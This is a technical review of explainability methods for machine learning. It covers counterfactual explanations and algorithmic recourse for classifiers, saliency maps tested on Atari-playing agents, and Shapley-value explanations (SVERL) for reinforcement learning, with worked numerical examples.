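Researchers have added to the two requirements in the original formula. Gajcin and Dusparic list seven requirements and check 14 methods for classifiers to see which of the seven each one addresses.

| Criterion | What it requires | Methods (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the desired output | 14 |
| Proximity | The total change is small | 14 |
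| Actionability | Features that a person can't change, such as country of origin, stay the same | 12 |
| Sparsity | Few features change | 7 |
| Closeness to real data | The changed input resembles real cases | 7 |
| Recourse | The person gets a series of actions that leads to the changed input | 5 |
| Causal consistency | The changes respect the effects that features have on one another | 4 |

These counts are somewhat too high. For example, the comparison credits the CERTIFAI method with recourse, although it produces a series of intermediate inputs, not actions. The methods also measure the same criterion differently. For closeness to real data, some use the distance to the nearest real case, while others use the density of cases along the path to the counterfactual or a generative model trained on the data.

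Closeness to real data is especially important for images. Wachter and colleagues noted that their search is almost the same as the one for adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. The altered image is a valid counterfactual and very close to the original, but a person comparing the two would learn nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues suspected that such images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and thought counterfactuals would not be reliable for images until researchers could describe that space better.

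The problem also occurs outside images. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that popular methods can return counterfactuals indistinguishable from adversarial examples. In its example, a loan applicant learns that an income of £55,000 would be enough, earns £55,100 and is still rejected. This can't happen in the linear loan model, but a neural network's output can rise and fall again over a small change in its input. Another approach is to change the classifier itself. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains models so that their counterfactuals are plausible and actionable. It builds on earlier findings that models tend to have more meaningful counterfactuals if they resist adversarial examples.

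### Several counterfactuals instead of one

A user who gets only the nearest counterfactual depends on the distance measure to have chosen well. The applicant may have no way to earn more but be able to sell her car and pay off some debt. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for a set of $k$ counterfactuals at once. Their method, DiCE, minimises

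$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{loss}\bigl(f(c_i), y\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}$$

The determinant of $K$ measures how different the counterfactuals are. It is 0 for two identical counterfactuals. If the distance is the average of the two scaled changes and the deviations are again 15 and 5, the determinant is about 0.06 for incomes of 55 and 56, and 0.84 for the counterfactual with the higher income paired with the one with the lower debt.

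DiCE also uses a hinge loss instead of a squared penalty. The hinge loss falls to zero once the output is a fixed margin past the threshold, whereas a squared penalty with a target of 1 keeps pushing the counterfactual further even after the model assigns the desired label. After the search, DiCE undoes small changes to continuous features as long as the label stays the desired one, so fewer features differ from the original input. Users can also set limits on features or keep them fixed.

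Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four data sets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, with 500 test inputs from each. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten. Restarting the search from random points, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, did as well on one of the loan data sets, but on the bail data most of the ten counterfactuals it produced were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's diverse sets were further from the original input, as expected from the formula.

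They also wanted to know how well someone could guess the model's other decisions from such a set. They used a simple program in place of people, which gave each new input the label of the nearest example it was given. With the original input and at most ten counterfactuals, the program predicted the model's decisions on nearby inputs about as accurately as LIME did with 5,000 samples. This suggests that the counterfactuals contain useful information about the model's behaviour near the input, but the experiment didn't test whether people would extract it.

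### From a counterfactual to something a person can do

DiCE sometimes suggested getting married as a way to earn more than $50,000, because the model had learned that married people in the data have higher incomes. The suggestion reflects the model accurately but is poor advice. Gajcin and Dusparic credit DiCE with causal consistency in their comparison, but Mothilal and colleagues, who created DiCE, say that its counterfactuals lack any causal knowledge. They propose filtering out impossible ones afterwards, such as those that combine a higher degree with a lower age.

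A change to one feature can alter others, so filtering doesn't solve the whole problem. The definition holds everything else constant, which a person usually can't do. Suppose the loan applicant borrows another 500 dollars for every 1,000 her income rises, perhaps because she moves to a better flat. When she earns 55, her debt will be 27.5 and her score 0.275, and the lender will turn her down again.

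Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that a causal link can also work in a person's favour. In their example, the applicant earns \$75,000 and has \$25,000 in the bank, and the model approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches \$225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of \$100,000 or a balance of \$30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to \$85,000 is enough. The calculation has three steps:

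1. Work out what is particular to this person. Savings from salary account for \$22,500 of the balance, so \$2,500 comes from elsewhere.
2. Set the salary to \$85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. The balance becomes \$25,500 + \$2,500 = \$28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, and use these steps to check whether the model would approve the person afterwards. They prove that making the changes in the nearest counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if no changed feature affects any other feature. Their approach also separates features that a person can act on from features that can change only as a result of other changes. Nobody can directly set their credit score, for instance, but paying off debt may raise it.

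In tests on 50 people whom a model had rated as credit risks, the actions taken from ordinary counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the causal method's actions for a logistic regression, and 65% more for a decision tree. This difference is expected, because the causal method minimises effort over a set of actions that includes the others. Its size depends on a causal model of four features, whose equations Karimi and colleagues estimated by linear regression. If that model is wrong, a person could follow the causal method's advice and still be rejected.

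The main weakness of causal recourse is that it depends on a causal model. Gajcin and Dusparic report that a follow-up study proved that no method can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. With only a diagram of which features affect which, a method can still find actions that will work with high probability. Wachter and colleagues had already argued that an accurate causal model of even a few personal characteristics is extremely hard to build and to explain.

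They also point out that counterfactuals can be used to find errors in the data, which needs no causal model. If the lender's file gives an income of 40 and the applicant really earns 55, the counterfactual shows her that she was refused the loan because of this mistake. Correcting the file won't change her debt. So causal links matter only if the user wants to change the facts rather than correct a record.

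### What happens when the model is retrained

A counterfactual can stop working when the model is retrained. The search stops as soon as it reaches the desired output, so the counterfactual lies close to the boundary between rejection and approval, and a small shift of that boundary can turn an approval into a rejection. Suppose retraining changes the loan model's coefficient for debt from −0.03 to −0.032. The applicant who has raised her income to 55 now scores 1.1 − 0.64 = 0.46 and is rejected. If she had cut her debt to 10 instead, she would score 0.48 and also be rejected.

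Jiang and colleagues list 35 methods for robust counterfactuals, 18 of which deal with changes to the model. The others deal with small differences in the input, people who don't carry out a change exactly, or several models that are equally accurate. The usual measure of success is *validity after retraining*, the share of counterfactuals that still get the desired prediction from the new model.

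One approach is to choose a counterfactual that still works under the worst expected change to the model. If both coefficients in the loan model can shift by up to 0.002, the least favourable combination is 0.018 for income and −0.032 for debt. The applicant would then need an income of 63.3 thousand, 8.3 thousand more than in the ordinary counterfactual. This calculation is easy for a linear model. ROAR, an early method of this type, handles neural networks by first approximating them with LIME. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) cites comparisons in which ROAR's counterfactuals often failed after retraining.

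Jiang and colleagues report that, for complex models, choosing a counterfactual with a higher score doesn't ensure that it stays valid after retraining, because the high score can be a narrow peak that disappears. Later methods therefore also require high scores for the surrounding inputs. Some go further and check every possible model within a set range of parameters, which gives a firm guarantee but takes much more computation.

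Kostrzewa and colleagues estimate the effect of retraining by training 40 models on resampled data and averaging the probability they give to the desired label for each training example. They then train a generative model of how real cases are distributed at each level of this average. The user sets a minimum level, and the method searches for a nearby, realistic input above it. Raising the minimum gives counterfactuals that are more robust but further from the original input, and does not require retraining the generative model.

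They report that the method is more robust than earlier ones on three data sets with between 2 and 23 features, but it has no formal guarantee. They also describe the minimum level as the share of models that must agree, but they apply it to the average of the models' probabilities. An average of 0.7 can mean that all 40 models give a probability of 0.7 and approve the applicant, or that 28 are certain she should be approved and 12 are certain she should not.

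Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, allows the alternative models to be of entirely different types, such as neural networks and decision trees. Given models $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and a limit $\delta$ on the cost $c$ of the change, he looks for

$$\min_{x'}\max_{i}\ \text{loss}\bigl(h_i(x'), 1\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x') \leq \delta$$

His algorithm starts by giving every model equal weight and finds the allowed change with the lowest weighted loss. It then increases the weight of the models for which this change gives the highest loss, and repeats. He proves that this converges if each round finds a nearly optimal change. His implementation for neural networks searches only locally, which doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal change, so he relies on experiments instead.

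There may be no change that every model would approve, either because the person would have to change more than they can or because the models have no approved applications in common. If one model approved only debts below 10 and another rejected them as a sign of too little credit history, no application could pass both. In experiments on six data sets, allowing larger changes generally helped, but requiring more diverse models to agree could substantially reduce the share of people for whom a change worked.

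Some research now looks for regions of counterfactuals instead of single points. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a framework that returns such a region, in which every counterfactual remains valid under small perturbations. An applicant who knew that any income between 55 and 70 would qualify could safely overshoot the target, but only while the lender kept the same model. A lender could handle retraining more simply by promising to approve anyone who meets the stated target within a year. It would then have to make some loans that it would refuse under its new model.

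## Saliency maps for a single action, and experiments that tested them

Researchers explain game-playing agents more often with saliency maps than by searching for counterfactuals. They make the same small change at many places on the screen, one place at a time, and map how much each change affects the agent's output. Most of this research uses games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, because agents can learn them from the pixels alone and viewers can follow what is happening.

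The procedure is much the same as for image classifiers, but an agent's network often has two kinds of output. In an *actor-critic* agent, the actor gives a probability for each action and the critic estimates the value of the current state, so the same screen can have one map for the choice of action and another for how well the game is going. A *deep Q-network* gives a value for each action, which mixes the two kinds of information.

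### Blurring and masking parts of the screen

Early maps for agents used gradients. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these maps hard to read and suspected that gradients often point towards images that could never appear in the game. They blurred a small patch of the screen instead. If $I_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of it, the altered frame is

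$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot \bigl(1 - M(i,j)\bigr) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is largest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades to zero around it, so only that neighbourhood becomes blurred. A grey square would add edges and a colour that the game doesn't have. A blur mostly removes information, for example about exactly where the ball is in Pong.

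The score of the patch is half the squared change in the actor's output:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the logits, the numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the last frame altered. The critic's map is computed in the same way from the change in the critic's value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues computed a score for every fifth pixel in each direction and interpolated the rest.

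Suppose blurring a patch changes three logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0). The score is 0.5, and the first action has become less likely. If the logits change to (3, 2, 1) instead, the score is 1.5, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the patch affects the action. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because the maps looked sharper.

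Their agents also had a memory, and the method alters only the newest frame, so the network may still have the ball's earlier positions. A low score for the ball can mean that the newest frame added little information about it, even if the agent was tracking it.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, removed whole objects. Their program slides a small picture of each kind of object over the screen to find matches, then paints over one object at a time with the background colour. If $s_o$ is the state without the object, its score is

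$$w = Q(s, a) - Q(s_o, a)$$

A positive score means that the agent expects a lower return without the object, as it might for a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man, and a negative score means that it expects a higher return, as it might for a ghost. The blur method squares its score, which removes the sign. Object masking also takes little compute, with only a couple of network runs per object. But it needs a picture of each object to look for, so it would miss a feature that nobody had thought of as an object.

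### SARFA: effects on the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a weakness of both methods with a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps Black's queen and rook with a bishop move. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but both methods highlight it because removing it makes White's position much worse whichever move White makes. A black pawn is also irrelevant to the trap. Removing it leaves the value of the chosen move unchanged but improves a different bishop move, which changes the policy.

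Their method, SARFA, combines two requirements. *Specificity* means that removing a feature should hurt the chosen action $\hat a$ more than the others. SARFA converts the action values into shares that add up to 1 and measures how much the chosen action's share falls:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

*Relevance* means that removing the feature should not rearrange the other actions. SARFA computes the shares again without the chosen action and measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

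$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The table applies this to an agent with three possible moves worth 2, 1 and 0, which plays the first.

| Effect of removing the feature | New values | Object-masking score | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move loses 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen move loses 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
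| Only the third move gains 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The top row resembles the white queen, and SARFA correctly gives it a score of zero. The bottom row resembles the pawn, and the relevance term lowers its score only from 0.59 to 0.48. Object masking handles this second case better, because the chosen move's value hasn't changed.

Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered in each of 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the players' marks better than maps from the two earlier methods did. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) object that this comparison measures agreement with human reasoning, while the maps are supposed to describe the agent's reasoning.

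### A shortcut planted in the picture

Checking a saliency map against an agent requires knowing what the agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues made this possible by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three games. The brightness of these pixels encoded the action a strong agent was most likely to choose, and new agents learned to predict that agent's actions. Control agents had the same training, but with random hint pixels.

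All the agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels for the agents that could use them. The maps also helped students in a small survey recognise the less robust agent.

*Feature salience – not task-informativeness – drives machine learning model explanations*, a 2026 paper, warns that tests with planted features can make a method look better than it is. Feature importance methods tend to highlight whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative. The paper names Atari games as a case to re-examine, because their important objects often contrast sharply with a plain background. This objection largely does not apply to the hint pixels. The control agents had similar pixels in the same place,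 so visual prominence alone would not explain why the maps differed.

Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to investigate weak agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several partly trained agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned zero reward rather than a penalty. They could check the rewards without relying on the maps.

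### Checking a reading by editing the network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) checked their interpretations of an agent more directly. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so the agent can't memorise a route. The agent had no memory of earlier frames.

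They applied Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer of the network instead of the pixels, with an inactive layer as the baseline and the value estimate as the output. They then grouped the layer's channels into a few features and looked at the game images that activated each feature most. Some of the features responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

The fully trained agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw until the agent could no longer avoid it. They also found false detections. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature and raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98% for one frame. In another frame, the agent's own figure activated the buzzsaw feature and lowered the estimate from 94% to 85%.

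To test whether the buzzsaw feature detected buzzsaws, they changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored this feature. They did the same with the feature for enemies moving left and ran each version of the model on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Levels failed at a buzzsaw | At an enemy moving left | At an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
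| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly caused the predicted kind of failure, though failures at enemies moving right also rose after the second edit, possibly because enemies can turn round. The match between predicted and actual failures is much stronger evidence for the labels than a plausible heat map, since a wrong label would have led to a wrong prediction.

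The test also showed that the explanation was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.2% of levels by hitting one, compared with 12.76% after the edit. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface didn't reveal. The edits also couldn't show whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the end of the level, because the two were always in the same place during training.

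Training on many different levels seems to have made the networks' features easier to interpret. Two researchers rated between 4% and 53% of the features as interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, depending on the rater and the network, and between 70% and 96% in networks trained on 100,000 levels. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and Hilton and colleagues consider it highly unproven that varied levels lead to interpretable features. If varied levels do have this effect, similar readings may be less reliable for the many Atari games that barely vary from one run to the next.

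### What researchers had concluded from saliency maps

Few researchers had tested their readings of saliency maps with experiments. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map for agents, and in 11 of them found 46 claims about agents that used the maps as evidence. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence.

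For one of those three, researchers placed an extra pellet next to a route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to the route, which supported the claim that it had memorised its path. Eight of the other claims came from Greydanus and colleagues. They had used hint pixels to test their method, but this did not test their explanations of particular strategies in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout.

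Some claims were too vague to test. One paper reported that an agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show this to be false. They recommend stating separately which concept the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour results. A testable version of the diver claim might be that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies in the same position.

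### Changing the game instead of the picture

An Atari game keeps an internal record of its state, such as the position of the ball and which bricks remain. It uses this record to draw the screen, which is the input to the agent's network. Blurring a patch changes the image after the game has drawn it but leaves the record unchanged, and the agent receives an image that the game could never have produced. Atrey and colleagues call this a *distortion*.

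They instead changed the game's internal state, from which the game rendered a new screen. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which researchers can set every variable. A change is *semantics-preserving* if it keeps the concept under study intact, such as shifting the wall in Breakout sideways while keeping a tunnel through it. A change is *fat-handed* if it also alters other things that matter. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

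Atrey and colleagues reasoned that an agent that has learned a general concept should respond to it similarly wherever it appears. For example, if an agent has learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel further to the left should also be salient. They trained one actor-critic agent on Breakout and another on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and tested three hypotheses with gradient, blur and object-masking maps.

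#### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel at one side, and the ball then bounces around behind the wall and destroys many bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and researchers had taken this as evidence that agents aim at it.

When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left together with the bricks, but the original pattern did not return. Mirroring the whole scene did not mirror the saliency map either. The tunnel's saliency evidently depended on where it was, not just on its being a tunnel.

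This is good evidence that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general. It may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in the place where it usually dug one. The experiment measured only saliency, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have steered the ball towards the moved tunnel.

#### Changing the score in Amidar

The score displayed in Amidar was often as salient as the player's own figure, possibly because the agent used the score to tell how far it had got along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers every few steps, fixing it at one value, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They ran 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps.

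All four changes affected the agent's reward to different degrees, usually because it died earlier, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. With object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 for the fixed score to 0.274 for the regular resets. With the blur method, it was between −0.10 and −0.02. The paper's text says that all but one of the object-masking correlations were statistically insignificant, but its table shows that only the one for the fixed score was insignificant. Even so, the correlations are weak, since the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

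Even that figure may be too high. If an agent died early, Atrey and colleagues set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps and kept the reward at its last value. Both would then be lower than in the original run, which alone could produce a positive correlation.

The lower rewards confirm that the score mattered, as the maps indicated. But the maps alone did not show which changes to the score would reduce the reward most, or that any change would reduce it.

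#### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Two tests did not support the hypothesis that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. The hypothesis came from saliency maps in which enemies close to the player seemed more salient than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its object-masking score ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved salient enemies closer or further away, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none of these figures was distinguishable from zero.

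Atrey and colleagues conclude that there was no substantial correlation in either case, but the blur maps don't quite fit this description. During ordinary play, their correlations were between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, so nearby enemies tended to be somewhat more salient, as the observers had thought. When the researchers moved the enemies, the effect almost disappeared, and only one enemy still had a statistically clear correlation, of −0.13. The pattern may have come from something else that varied with distance during play, such as the part of the maze the player was in.

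### The right pixels and the wrong story

A saliency map shows how much the network's output would change if a patch of one frame lost its information, but people usually interpret these maps in terms of a concept, a strategy and a whole stretch of play. The same pixels can correspond to several concepts. A bright patch at the edge of the Breakout wall might mean that the network is responding to the tunnel, the corner of the screen or the point where the ball is about to arrive, and the map would look the same in each case.

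*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that saliency maps for agents trained on Pong highlight the ball and both paddles. It also reports that the agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate how high the ball is. They can do this because the game's built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below it, which keeps the paddle at nearly the same height as the ball. The maps correctly highlight the opponent's paddle, but a viewer would naturally misunderstand why it matters and might conclude that the agents follow the ball and keep an eye on their opponent.

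Changing the game can distinguish between the two explanations. The paper introduces HackAtari, a set of modified games. In one of them, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for someone who watches the ball, but an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle loses its source of information.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without further evidence. A map can suggest a hypothesis, which someone then has to test by other means. This applies even when the maps were successful. In CoinRun, they suggested that a certain feature detected buzzsaws, but the evidence came from editing the network.

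In all three case studies, a reasonable interpretation failed or went unsupported when tested. The studies covered only two games with one agent each, so they don't show how often such interpretations are wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey of methods for studying the internal workings of networks, gives similar advice. It recommends feature importance for triage, debugging and first audits, but not as the only evidence about a model's internal computation.

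### Later benchmarks

Researchers can automatically test the narrower question of whether a map identifies the right pixels. In 2021, Huber and colleagues tested five methods on deep Q-networks trained on four Atari games. They first randomised the networks' weights, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for image classifiers, and most methods passed this test. However, the blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though this layer most directly affects the decision. Replacing the method's formula with one that considers only the chosen action largely solved the problem, while using black instead of blur made hardly any difference.

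They then tested whether the highlighted pixels affected the output. They obscured the whole screen, uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient, and recorded how quickly the output for the original action recovered. They measured the action value, which mostly reflects how good the state is, and the *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than average in that state. The table gives the results for Frostbite, averaged over 1,000 states. Higher numbers are better.

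| Map | Action value, black screen | Advantage, black screen | Action value, random pixels | Advantage, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 5.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Blur | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| SARFA | 1.53 | 1.22 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Random map | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

When the screen was hidden with black pixels, covering patches with black squares was best at finding what affected the action value, and SARFA was best at finding what affected the advantage. When the screen was hidden with random pixels, a map of random numbers did better than all three methods. Huber and colleagues then ran the black-square method with grey squares instead. This version did well when random pixels hid the screen (3.54 for the action value in Frostbite), but only about as well as a random map when black pixels did. Each map therefore mostly showed how sensitive the network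 was to one kind of damage to the image.

The difference between the two outputs also matters for reading a map. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the game's score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. The score may be so prominent on many maps partly because it is a good indicator of how well a game is going, even when it has no bearing on the next move. In Amidar, however, it clearly affected the agent's actions as well.

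Newer work has added methods and common tests. *XRL-Bench* (2024) provides a shared set of environments and measures of fidelity and stability. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a separate model to produce a map for each action, and reports that these maps are more faithful than those of five other methods in six environments. Such benchmarks can identify methods that pick out the wrong pixels, but a viewer could still get the wrong idea about tunnels in Breakout from a method that scores perfectly on them.

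Researchers also still lack agents whose inner workings they know. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the case of the hint pixels, where they knew the answer because they had added the pixels themselves. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program that exactly reproduces the screens of 64 games. Researchers could use it to check whether an explanation method correctly traces a pixel back to the part of the game's code that produced it. Maier and colleagues have so far shown only that this is feasible, and they fully know the mechanism of the console but not that of a network trained to play on it.

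## Shapley values for an agent's actions, returns and value estimates

Two saliency maps of the same game screen can differ because one explains the agent's choice of action and the other its estimate of how well the game is going. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, built a framework around this difference. They call it SVERL, and Beechey and colleagues extended it in 2025 to cover three things that someone might want to explain:

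- *Behaviour* is the probability that the agent takes a particular action in a state.
- An *outcome* is the return that the agent can expect to collect from that state.
- A *prediction* is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by someone watching it.

Outcomes and predictions are easy to confuse because both concern the return, but they differ in who can't see an unknown feature. For an outcome, the agent can't see it, so it may act differently and collect a different return. For a prediction, only the forecaster lacks the feature, while the agent still sees everything and acts as usual.

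In each case, SVERL calculates Shapley values as SHAP does for a classifier, with the state features as the players.

### What the agent does without a feature

A trained policy needs a complete state as its input, so it doesn't specify what the agent would do without one of the features. Researchers could train a new agent without that feature, but it might learn a quite different policy. They could also replace the feature with a placeholder, but the agent has never learned what the placeholder means.

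SVERL uses the agent's own experience instead. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ for a long time spends a certain share of its steps in each state. If it knows only the features in a set $C$, SVERL takes all the states that match those features and averages the policy's action probabilities over them, weighted by these shares:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s', a)$$

This is conditional sampling with the states the agent visits as the reference distribution, so it needs no fixed training data. Beechey and colleagues prove that, among policies that use only the known features, this one has the smallest mean squared difference from the original.

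The outcome calculation uses the same averaged policy, but only in the state that the user wants to explain:

$$\tilde v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr]$$

Here $\mu$ follows $\tilde\pi$ whenever the agent is in state $s$ and the original policy $\pi$ everywhere else. Any change in the return therefore comes from what the agent couldn't see in that one state. For predictions, SVERL averages the value estimates $\hat v$ of the matching states, and nobody's behaviour changes:

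$$\hat v_s(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v(s')$$

### The road sign

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the three targets with a self-driving car that follows road signs. The state features are the direction and distance on the sign. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, so the car turns right. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, so the car turns left.

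Suppose the car uses only the direction and turns at random when the direction is hidden. At the first junction, its probability of turning right is 1 if it has the direction and 0.5 if it doesn't, whether or not it has the distance. The direction therefore scores 0.5 for turning right, and the distance scores 0. Another car might turn right if it is given either a right-pointing arrow or a distance of 10 miles. The first cue it is given raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each cue scores 0.25.

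The outcome scores depend on the rewards. Every turn gives a reward of −1, reaching the destination gives 10, and a car that leaves the map ends its trip there. At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the sign affects which way the car turns but not how far it travels. The return is therefore 8 whichever features the car observes, and both features score 0 for either car.

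At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The correct turn returns 9, the wrong turn returns −1, and a random choice returns 4 on average. The direction scores 5 for the car that reads only the direction, while each cue scores 2.5 for the car that accepts either one.

For the prediction scores, someone who knows the car is at a junction but can't see the sign would estimate a return of 8.5, halfway between 8 and 9. Either cue is enough to identify the junction. The table gives the scores for the car that accepts either cue.

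| Junction | Turning as it does (behaviour) | Return (outcome) | Estimated return (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 for each cue | 0 for each cue | −0.25 for each cue |
| Second | 0.25 for each cue | 2.5 for each cue | 0.25 for each cue |

In this example, Beechey and colleagues stipulated what each car does when it can't see a cue. SVERL's own rule would give 0.25 to each cue even for the car that reads only the direction, because that car has seen only two signs, and on those signs the distance reveals the direction. The two cars behave identically at both junctions, so SVERL gives them the same values, although a misprinted distance might mislead the other car and would never affect the one that reads only the direction.

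Marginal sampling would distinguish them. It would test the first car on a sign that points left and gives 10 miles, and would correctly show that only the direction matters. Beechey and colleagues generally avoid this approach because they consider a policy's response to an impossible state uninterpretable. That objection is reasonable for an agent in a closed game, but a safety engineer who wants to know how the car handles faulty signs would need these tests.

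### One gridworld, three sets of scores

The differences between the targets are clearer in a small gridworld that appears in both papers. The agent starts on square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. From square 1 it must go east to square 2, and from there north through squares 3 and 4 to the goal. The reward is −1 for each move and 10 for reaching the goal, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The state features are the agent's coordinates, x and y. The agent spends 1/7 of its steps on square 1 and 2/7 on each of the other three, and never visits a fifth square.

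If the agent is on square 1 and knows neither coordinate, it goes east with probability 1/7 and otherwise bumps into the wall to the north. It wastes six moves on average, so its expected return is 0. If it knows x, it can tell that it is on square 1, and it goes east at once for a return of 6. If it knows only y, it can't tell whether it is on square 1 or square 2, so it goes east with probability 1/3 and its expected return is 4.

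The outcome score for x is therefore the average of 6 (when x comes first) and 2 (when it comes second), which is 4. For y it is the average of 4 and 0, which is 2. The same calculation with action probabilities and value estimates gives the other scores in the table.

| Square and best move | Feature | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, east | x | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| 1, east | y | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |
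| 2, north | x | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 2, north | y | −0.10 | −0.17 | −1.02 |

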